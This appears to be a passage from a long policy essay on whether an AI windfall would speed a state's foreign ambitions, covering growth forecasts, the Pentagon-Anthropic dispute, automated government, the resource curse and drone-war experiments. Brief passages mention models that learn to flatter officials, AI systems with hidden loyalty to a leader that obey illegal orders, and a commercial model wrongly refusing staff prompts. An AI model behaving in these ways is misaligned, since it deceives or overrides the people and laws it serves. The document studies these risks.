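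For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists and skilled forecasters. The median economist predicted American growth of 2.5 per cent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. When asked to suppose that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists raised their median forecast for the late 2040s only to 3.5 per cent, while people working on AI in companies and policy institutes raised theirs to 5.3 per cent. The economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and they expected shortages of energy, chips and data centres. On average, they gave this scenario of rapid AI progress a probability of only 14 per cent.

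The survey also showed that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Published estimates are even further apart. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's calculation that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite Anton Korinek's model of a world after AGI, in which productivity could grow by more than 18 per cent a year. Both could be right, because Acemoglu was estimating the effects of AI that businesses might realistically adopt soon, and Korinek those of AGI.

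### What the American figures show so far

By late 2026 AI had produced a large investment boom, but there was much less sign of a productivity boom. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 per cent in the second. Business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 per cent, with investment in information processing equipment up 37.4 per cent and investment in software up 9.6 per cent.

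Estimates of AI's contribution to US economic growth vary. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) put it at a third. In November, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Slok had earlier noted that productivity gains were limited.

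Investment figures can overstate what the country gained, because gross domestic product counts only what a country produces itself. If an American company buys $1 million of foreign chips, statisticians add $1 million for investment and subtract $1 million for imports, so the direct effect is zero. The economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that AI-related imports subtracted about as much in the third quarter as AI-related investment added, so most of the direct boost cancelled out. His comparison did not separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people at home. Davidson's worry about foreign suppliers is also a practical one, because the United States is buying much of the hardware for its AI boom from abroad.

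The boom is also running into shortages at home. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 per cent as data centres squeezed out home building. The economist Dean Baker noted that spending on other structures had been falling since the start of 2025 and that many businesses could not find construction workers. Computer prices rose at a rate of 13.1 per cent, according to his *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026). The sceptical economists had predicted bottlenecks like these. But companies have to build data centres before they can use them, so figures for 2026 are a poor guide to what the investment will eventually yield.

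### How much the argument about ambition needs

The United States widened its aims in the 1890s although it was nowhere near able to dominate Britain or Germany, so a windfall could matter without giving any country a decisive advantage. To shorten the lag by size alone, the windfall would have to change relative power noticeably faster than it changed in the American case. The table shows how long a leading country would take to double its output relative to its rivals if the rivals kept growing by 2.5 per cent a year.

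| Leader's annual growth | Source of the growth figure | Years to double relative to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Economists' forecast for rapid AI progress (Karger and colleagues) | 71 |
| 5.3% | AI specialists' forecast for rapid AI progress (Karger and colleagues) | 26 |
| 10% | Fast case for 2040 (Jones and Tonetti) | 10 |
| 30% | Minimum expected by 2040 (Bayesian Investor) | 3 |

With annual growth of 3.5 per cent, there is hardly a windfall, and AI could shorten the lag only in other ways, such as by helping the government use more of the country's existing wealth. At 10 per cent, the leader would gain as much on its rivals in one decade as the United States gained on Britain in two. At 30 per cent, the leader's economy would grow to about two and a half times its starting size relative to its rivals' within one four-year presidential term, before voters had a chance to reconsider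 who should hold that much power.

Diffusion would lengthen all these times. If the leader grew by 10 per cent a year and its rivals by 8 per cent, doubling its relative size would take 38 years instead of 10. A lead of only a year or two would probably change a country's relative wealth little, though it might matter more in weapons or intelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with the fastest gains in fields that need few slow experiments. A government might then acquire powerful new tools well before anything unusual appeared in the growth figures.

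A stronger version of the argument holds that nobody could check the leader or make it keep its promises. That would take a far larger windfall. If the United States grew by 10 per cent a year for a decade while everyone else grew by 2.5 per cent, its share of world output would rise from a quarter to about 40 per cent, still short of the half that Davidson thinks it would need to outgrow the rest. At 30 per cent growth, its share would reach nearly 80 per cent, but only if other countries failed to copy it for the whole decade.

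## Would automated government turn wealth into state power faster?

A government can use an AI windfall abroad only after it gets control of part of the windfall. If a country's output doubled from 100 to 200 while the government's share rose from 10 to 30 per cent, state power would rise sixfold, from 10 to 60.

The share is hard to change because many rich countries already collect a third or more of their output in taxes, which cannot realistically triple, and most of the money goes to pensions, health care and other commitments. The 10 per cent is better understood as the part that a government is free to redirect. AI could enlarge that part by improving tax collection or making existing services cheaper to run. In the United States after 1877, reformers needed about two decades to make a much more modest improvement.

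### Who gets the windfall first

Customers pay the AI companies that own the models, so the windfall would reach those companies before it reached the treasury. Suppose output doubles to 200 and the government still directs 10 per cent of the original 100, but only 2 per cent of the new 100. State power rises from 10 to 12, while resources outside the government's control grow from 90 to 188. Tax law could produce a gap like this for some years, because a company that spends its earnings on more data centres can usually deduct much of the cost and report little taxable profit.

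CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a Washington think tank's report on rivalry between the United States and China, argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The country that built it would still have to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which CNAS thinks might sometimes be unworkable. The report describes its method as informed speculation.

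But a government can take part of the windfall without waiting for taxes, by using the models itself. American defence and intelligence agencies have done so since 2024.

### From revenue to command

To turn wealth into influence abroad, a state first has to collect revenue. AI could find underpayments in minutes by comparing tax returns with bank records. But a government that wanted a large part of the AI companies' profits would probably need a new tax, which AI could not pass.

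Automated collection can also multiply mistakes. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes two cases involving much simpler software than today's. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove the debts were wrong. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as one sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. Caseworkers could in theory review each file, but in practice a high-risk label led to rigid enforcement. Both schemes ended in national inquiries.

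The next step is buying. Software could write specifications, compare bids and check contracts in days, but governments often buy slowly on purpose, to prevent corruption and keep out hostile suppliers. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). AI might check records faster, but officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Once an agency has ordered ships or missiles, how quickly they are built depends on factories, their suppliers and their electricity supply.

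AI could probably save the most time in staffing. A ministry that needs a thousand more analysts has to find, vet and train them, which takes years. With AGI, it could run a thousand more copies of a model as soon as it had the computing power. Many official acts would still require a human being with legal authority to sign them. (Machines could also replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an order, which affects consent as well as speed.)

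American agencies have gained access to AI quickly, but that does not show how much faster they now work. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025, and five months later Anthropic announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government. The California court recorded Anthropic's evidence that, apart from the argument over usage terms, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, but officials can like a tool that does not clear a backlog any sooner. The commercial version had also caused at least one problem, refusing some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

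Planning would speed up too. An AI system could draft an aid programme or a war plan overnight and test it against hundreds of scenarios. But plans often stall because departments disagree, and faster drafting wouldn't resolve that. Foreign governments would also still decide at their own pace whether to agree to a base or a trade deal.

The last step is command. Leaders can already send an order in seconds, but they need forces able to carry it out. Autonomous drones could help because they take less time to build than a destroyer and don't need pilots with years of training.

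On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous weapons through the armed forces. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon therefore expects to need a year just to get the new headquarters working.

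Creating a combatant command requires an act of Congress, but the memo says that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command would also have its own purchasing powers. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) cites reporting by The Intercept that these powers are designed in a way that would thwart effective oversight, and that former officials warned of waste and fraud. If the plan works, officials will have removed some of the delay by changing the rules, which they could have done without AI, though AI gave them a reason to do it.

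### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also try to direct the companies that own the technology. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to write a similar clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

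Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the military. WFMD, a local radio station, reported a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits.

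On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts.

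The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and violated the procurement statute. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after the designation.

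On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas had worried at the hearing in May that Claude might behave unpredictably, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

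The dispute is mixed evidence about how easily a government can take control of AI. The Pentagon put much of Anthropic's business at risk within days, and Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The two restrictions were weak because they existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. Yet the Pentagon's threats failed to get Anthropic to remove them. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers only because several companies had good models. If one company were far ahead, its refusal would hurt the government much more, and the government would have a stronger motive to compel it.

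If the appeals ruling stands, it will help the government in future negotiations. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

### Stopping a model and directing one

The Commerce Department acted even faster on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A day later, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check the nationality of so many users (Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026).

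The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In a statement quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic replied that the risks were no different from those of models already on the market, and that a narrow flaw should not force the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the whole order less than three weeks after issuing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

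Lawfare reported that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Critics from different political camps thought the government had given itself a new power. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, said the order imposed the same mandatory approval that a recent executive order had ruled out. The left-leaning Center for American Progress described the result as de facto licensing.

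One day is a very short time for a state to gain control of such valuable technology, but the order only stopped people from using it. American customers and cybersecurity specialists in partner countries lost access to the models. For a few weeks the United States had fewer usable resources, and its government gained no money, staff or weapons in exchange. The order may also have reduced American influence. In *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it.

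The administration has been much gentler when it wanted companies to take on new duties. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of all kinds. The accord contained four voluntary commitments and no dates.

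In December, each company agreed to deadlines for its commitments, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each must form a team to monitor safety and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define how much oversight they get. None of these commitments gives the government revenue, computing power or a right to direct the models.

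In 2026, the American government could take a model away from its users much more easily than it could make a company serve its purposes. That difference may not last, because the Defense Production Act was available in February, and a government that was losing a war, or thought it was about to, might use it.

### The Chancellor Trap

A faster administration could also leave leaders with less real control over it. Niu bases this argument on imperial China, where emperors had the right to decide but relied on others to gather, sort and summarise the facts. The practical capacity to govern passes to whoever handles the information, while the ruler keeps the formal authority and the blame.

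Niu draws examples from three Chinese dynasties. Under the Qin, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted officials who had called it a deer. After that, nobody dared contradict him. Tang emperors found their civil service too slow in wartime and sent military orders through palace eunuchs, who came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Under the Ming, officials drafted the emperor's replies for him, and approving a draft took much less effort than writing a new one.

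Modern AI systems can do all of these things at once. A model trained on people's ratings may learn to agree with them, a search system selects the documents that an official reads, and officials may be quick to sign a polished draft. The Tang case is the most relevant to a state that wants to act quickly, because the emperors lost control through a measure they had adopted to act faster.

Niu also looked for signs of the trap in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024 by comparing a United Nations index of online public services with a public database of AI failures. When a country's services became more digital, the database was less likely to contain any failure from that country in the following year. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in that likelihood, though the estimate is imprecise (coefficient −1.004, standard error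 0.498). A second test gave a somewhat clearer result but could use only six of the countries. Digital services had no clear relation to the number of failures per person.

Niu acknowledges that these data cannot distinguish a government that has fewer failures from one that hides them better. The data are also only loosely connected to AI in government, because the index measures how many services a state offers online, not how much AI its officials use, and the database includes failures by private companies. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are stronger evidence, because in both cases serious harm built up for years under highly digital administrations before their governments corrected it.

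If Niu is right, automation could shorten the time between a leader's decision and the state's action while making the decision worse. Automation could also make the state dependent on systems it cannot check. The Pentagon's lawyers said they could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models, and Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". A government that replaced Claude with another company's model would have the same problem. Niu recommends that AI systems record which documents they leave out, and that officials be required to pause and examine the evidence before they approve high-stakes decisions. These safeguards would use up some of the time that automation saved, so a government racing a rival would be tempted to skip them.

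### Which delays would shrink

The delays most likely to fall from years to months are in work that is mostly reading, writing and calculating, such as building up a staff of analysts, auditing companies' taxes, preparing large contracts and planning operations. This assumes AI close to AGI and agencies willing to rely on it. Building shipyards, power stations and chip factories would still take years, at least until robots could do most of the construction.

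Legal delays are harder to predict because they depend on politics. A legislature can pass a law in a week if its members are frightened, but may never pass it if they are divided. Raising the government's share of national power from 10 to 30 per cent would probably take new taxes or compulsion, so the sixfold gain depends more on politics than on software.

Automating paperwork would save proportionately less time on military capabilities that also require construction. Suppose a new capability takes 48 months: 18 for planning and paperwork, 6 for legislation and 24 for construction. If AI made only the planning and paperwork ten times faster, the total would fall to about 32 months. A capability that needed the same preparation but no construction would take about 8 months instead of 24. Intelligence analysis, cyber operations and propaganda can run largely on computers that a government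 already has or can rent, so a state could become more ambitious in these fields first, well before it had the ships or bases to pursue its ambitions elsewhere.

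## Would a government funded by AI still need its citizens' consent?

A government with the money and staff for a wider foreign policy still needs its people to go along with it. Elections are only part of this. Rulers bargain with the people whose taxes, work and obedience they need, and even a dictator has to keep soldiers and clerks at their posts. A government that got its income from AI companies and its staff from AI systems would have less reason to bargain.

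In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) say people keep a state tied to their interests both explicitly, through votes, petitions and protests, and implicitly, because the state needs human beings to do its work. Tax collectors, for instance, rely on most people paying without being forced. They trace public education and wider political rights partly to governments' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers. They think people underrate this implicit influence because no state has ever been free of it.

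### Three versions of the argument

According to an argument called the intelligence curse, a government living on AI income would have little financial incentive to invest in its citizens. Rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource and not on taxing their citizens' work, already have this problem. A ruler who sells oil gains little revenue from good schools, so he may not build them. AI could leave citizens worse off than oil does, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need people to staff their offices and armies. AI income might not run out, and AI could do much of that work. An early sign of the curse would be a rise in the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, towards the share that oil supplies in Norway (about 30 per cent) or Saudi Arabia (about 75 per cent). In 2022, corporate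 taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without a selfish ruler. Each ministry adopts AI because it works better than the staff it replaces, or because a rival country has done so. Legislators ask AI systems what a law should say, and later what it means. AI companies spend part of their growing profits to influence policy and public opinion. Elections continue, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that voters, and eventually politicians too, would lose influence over the important decisions.

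Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a more deliberate danger. Power is spread across a society partly because leaders rely on many people who might refuse their orders. Leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal to themselves. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, since many people would push for government AI systems that put the law above loyalty to any officeholder. Its recommendations include writing that requirement into contracts, auditing systems for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers.

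These differences matter for foreign policy. The intelligence curse and the replacement of disobedient staff both leave somebody in charge, whose personal aims might grow. Under gradual disempowerment, a state might expand because its competing departments and machines push it to, even if no leader has become more ambitious. Other states would find it harder to get a promise of restraint from such a state, because nobody would be able to keep it.

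### What oil did to accountability

Oil is the best historical test of the intelligence curse, because it has already let some governments do without much of their citizens' money. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Among countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960, or at independence if that came later, none with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic by 2008. Ross also cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

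The usual explanation is that oil money lets a ruler cut taxes and spend more on potential opponents, so fewer people demand a say. In an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, a treatment involving taxation led villagers to monitor their officials more closely, while a treatment involving a windfall did not. This is unusually direct evidence of a link between taxes and scrutiny, but watching a village official is much easier than restraining a national government.

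In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo disputed the whole pattern. Oil countries might differ from others in some lasting way, such as their history, that would have made them less democratic even without oil. To control for such differences, they compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. They found no resource curse, and concluded that 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited politically or felt no effect.

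Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly correct. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the producers' rate, and at five times the rate of the larger producers. Andersen and Ross also found that Haber and Menaldo had misjudged the 53 countries by treating an oil country as unharmed if it became slightly more democratic, even though countries without oil had become much more so.

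Oil began to hold back democracy only once rulers controlled the income from it. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. The producing countries' governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976.

In this respect, AI in 2026 is more like oil in 1960 than oil in 1980, because private companies receive the income and the American government has yet to claim much of it. An AI boom would not by itself turn the United States into a rentier state. The government would first have to raise taxes on AI companies or take ownership of them, which might be easier than it was for the oil states because the companies are on its own territory.

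Scholars still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point to large differences between regions and to substantial evidence that no political curse exists. Most of the oil-rich countries that have never become democratic are in the Middle East and North Africa, so it is hard to separate the effect of oil from the effects of other things they have in common.

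The findings for democracies are weaker still. Some of the studies Ross reviewed suggest that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and a few find that it harms only democracies that are poor or have weak institutions. Seven studies of windfalls within countries, two of them in the United States, found that extra money helped elected local officials stay in office. In one of the studies from Brazil, the advantage lasted only one election. If AI income works like oil income, it would probably help China's government resist pressure for democracy, but its effect on the American government is much harder to predict.

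### Norway, Oman and the limits of the comparison

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable, fairly honest civil service. It is still a democracy, and its national fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden has warned that it is hard to know how far other countries could copy this.

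Statistical work also suggests that it matters whether good institutions come before the windfall. *Oil discoveries and democracy* compares countries that had a surge in oil discoveries with estimates of how they would have developed without one. Democracy was on average 8 per cent lower than estimated, and the effect depended on the quality of the countries' institutions. But Ross warns that windfalls can damage the institutions meant to manage them.

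Norway shows that a strong democracy can survive a large new income from oil and gas. But its government still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from other sources, and it needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. No country has yet tested whether a democracy can survive if its government has such an income and no longer needs workers, officials and soldiers.

Some rulers look after their citizens even when they do not need their money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil wealth, infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on the public when they fear a revolt.

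That explanation makes the automation of police and armies especially important. A ruler who no longer needs taxes may still fear that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines could detect a revolt early and put it down without soldiers, the ruler would have less to fear and therefore less reason to be generous.

### What citizens would still have

Citizens of a democracy would still have their votes. Pensioners pay less tax on wages than younger people and rarely serve in the army, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. A population living on AI income might use its votes in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners have working relatives who also vote, and because human officials currently count the ballots and carry out the result.

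Kulveit and colleagues expect citizens to keep their votes after those votes have lost their influence. Voters can punish a government only for what they understand, and they might depend on AI systems to explain policies that other AI systems had written. A government that needed its people less would also lose less by restricting their rights. It is plausible that this would tempt governments, but whether they gave in would depend on courts, legislatures and rival parties, which could remain strong for a long time.

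Courts and property rights offer some protection too. A citizen who owns shares in an AI company has an income that does not depend on the government's goodwill, and can sue if the government takes it. Anthropic's lawsuits in 2026 showed the value and the limits of this protection, since one federal court ruled for the company and another against it. Judges also need officials to obey their rulings, and a government could ignore those rulings more easily if it were staffed by machines that follow a leader's orders even when the orders are illegal.

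Public opposition could also grow before citizens lose their leverage. The intelligence curse would take hold only after machines had replaced most workers. Until then, employers and governments would still need people, and those who expect AI to take their jobs could vote, strike and protest for a share of the income from AI or limits on automation. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time, because companies gain from automation at every step and can spend some of the gains on persuading the public to accept it. People could organise more easily against sudden job losses than gradual ones.

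### Taxing AI income

Governments that now rely on taxing wages would need another source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise:

maximum revenue ÷ output = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of national income, and ε measures how much less people work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and labour's share is 60 per cent, the most a wage tax can raise is 46 per cent of output. If labour's share falls to 10 per cent, the maximum is under 10 per cent. American governments now collect about 25 per cent of output in taxes of all kinds. With ε still at 0.5, a wage tax could not raise that much if labour's share fell below about 29 per cent, even at a tax rate of nearly 90 per cent. Wages might still rise in absolute terms if output grew fast enough.

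Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving first to taxes on consumption. A rate of about 37.5 per cent would replace all current American tax revenue. If AI systems later use a growing share of resources for purposes that involve no human consumption, governments would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best annual rate for that tax is about 4 per cent, equal to the rate at which people discount the future.

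A government could therefore stay solvent, but that does not preserve the bargain between rulers and citizens. If people live on government payments, a tax on their spending only takes back some of what they received, so they could not put pressure on the government by refusing to pay it.

Who owns the AI wealth matters more for consent than how much income citizens receive from it. Korinek and Lockwood discuss both sovereign wealth funds, in which the state invests on the public's behalf, and universal basic capital, which would spread ownership of AI companies among citizens. Both could give people the same income. But a state fund puts the money in the government's hands, as oil did, whereas citizens who owned shares would have something the government needed to tax. Universal basic capital therefore looks better for preserving the government's need for consent, provided that people cannot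 easily sell or lose their shares.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small units in which language models process text. Consumers would pay a surcharge on their use of AI, and the companies that provide the computing power would verify the token count. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt the tax early, while governments still have an incentive to help their citizens. But a very successful token tax would make a government depend on AI income, which is what Irwin and colleagues fear. The tax's effect on consent would depend on whether citizens had a legal right to the proceeds.

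The tax would also go to the country where people used the AI, not the one that hosted it. Other countries would then keep more of the windfall, and the leading state would gain less power relative to them. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the leading AI countries might block such a tax.

### Would freer rulers want more abroad?

A government that no longer needed its citizens would not necessarily expand abroad. Its leaders might spend the money on palaces, or on staying in power. In some of the models Ross reviews, resource income makes office more valuable, so rulers put more effort into keeping it. A ruler preoccupied with rivals at home may have little interest in distant countries.

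Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, tested whether oil makes states more aggressive, using data on 170 countries from 1945 to 2001. Colgan counted the disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force to change the status quo. He defined a petrostate as a state whose net oil export revenue was at least 10 per cent of its economic output, and a revolutionary government as one whose leader took power through force or mass unrest and then transformed the country's institutions. The table gives the estimated number of disputes that an otherwise typical state would start each year.

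| | Other government | Revolutionary government |
|---|---|---|
| Not a petrostate | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Petrostate | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Oil made little difference to how aggressive ordinary governments were, but revolutionary governments with oil were far more aggressive than those without it. Colgan's explanation is that oil both encourages and discourages aggression. It pays for weapons and protects leaders from punishment at home, and Colgan found no case of a petrostate's leader losing power because of a foreign adventure. But exporters also need peaceful trade. Leaders who already want to change the world use their freedom to act abroad, while others mostly protect their oil sales.

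The argument that an AI windfall would shorten the lag therefore holds only if leaders want to do more abroad than their public would allow. Ulysses Grant did, and he would have annexed the Dominican Republic if the Senate had not blocked him. But William McKinley did not in early 1898, when he was trying to stay out of European complications. If the public is more warlike than its leaders, freeing the leaders from the need for public consent would make the state more cautious.

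Colgan's evidence includes a total of only 125 years of revolutionary rule across all petrostates, and it is strongest for the Middle East. It would leave out a ruler who bought ports or paid foreign politicians without threatening anyone. Trade might also restrain a country that leads in AI less than it restrains an oil exporter. That country would have customers to lose if it sold AI services worldwide, but not if it kept its best systems at home and made most of what it needed.

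A windfall might also change who becomes leader. Oil does not seem to bring more revolutionaries to power. They governed petrostates in 15.8 per cent of the years Colgan studied and other states in 15.6 per cent. But Ross cites a Brazilian study that found larger transfers from the central government attracted less educated candidates for mayor, and an Indian study that found mineral booms helped candidates with criminal records win. Large sums of public money can evidently attract people who want to control them, though neither study shows that such people have larger ambitions abroad.

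## Do cheaper and less deadly wars weaken public restraint?

The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that if a government needed its citizens' consent to start a war, they would hesitate, because they would have to fight in it, pay for it and repair the damage. A ruler who bore none of these burdens could go to war on a whim. Kant also wanted states to agree not to borrow for war. He called public credit a dangerous "facility in making war", since it let a government spend enormous sums long before taxpayers had to repay them.

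If Kant was right, AI could weaken public restraint even in a country where every citizen kept the vote, because machines could do more of the fighting and income from AI could pay for it. Nobody has tested this with a fully automated army, but researchers have studied how people react when drones replace soldiers and when borrowing replaces taxes.

### Wars without casualties

The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties mounted. Later researchers disagreed about how much casualties matter compared with whether a war seems justified and likely to succeed. When the United States began using armed drones, critics such as John Kaag and Sarah Kreps warned of moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when somebody else bears the consequences. A public that no longer feared for its own soldiers might approve wars it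 would otherwise have refused.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018) tested this worry in a series of experiments in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*. They showed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults a mock news story about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. Each person read that drones, piloted aircraft or paratroopers would carry out the attack, then rated the plan on a seven-point scale. The odds of giving the plan the highest rating were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones. For example, if half the readers had given the drone plan the highest rating, about 42 per cent would have given it to the paratrooper plan. People rated the plan about as highly with piloted aircraft as with drones. A second sample of 1,202 people, recruited from an online labour market, gave similar results.

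Readers expected more American casualties from a paratrooper attack, but they did not think drones were more likely to succeed or less likely to kill civilians. The safety of American personnel therefore seems to best explain the extra support.

Another experiment varied the purpose of the attack as well as the method. About 300 people read each of its twelve stories, in which the United States would strike terrorists who were planning to attack it, stop Yemen from firing on oil tankers, protect a friendly government from rebels, or end atrocities against minorities. Sending troops instead of drones cut the probability of support by 15 to 20 percentage points for the last three purposes, and by about half as much for counterterrorism. Drones therefore raised support most for the wars that were least necessary for American security, which are also the ones a state would fight if it were widening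 its aims.

But the purpose mattered more than the method. People were more willing to send ground troops against terrorists than to send drones for any of the other purposes. Depending on the purpose, roughly 20 to 40 per cent opposed even a drone attack.

Walsh and Schulzke also tested directly for moral hazard, which here would mean that drones make people care less about whether an attack is necessary. About 1,150 people read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge, and half of them learned that alternatives, such as flying in more Iraqi troops, were likely to work. Good alternatives lowered support by 10 to 20 percentage points whichever method the story described, so people did not ignore them when the attack used drones.

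### What people infer from a drone

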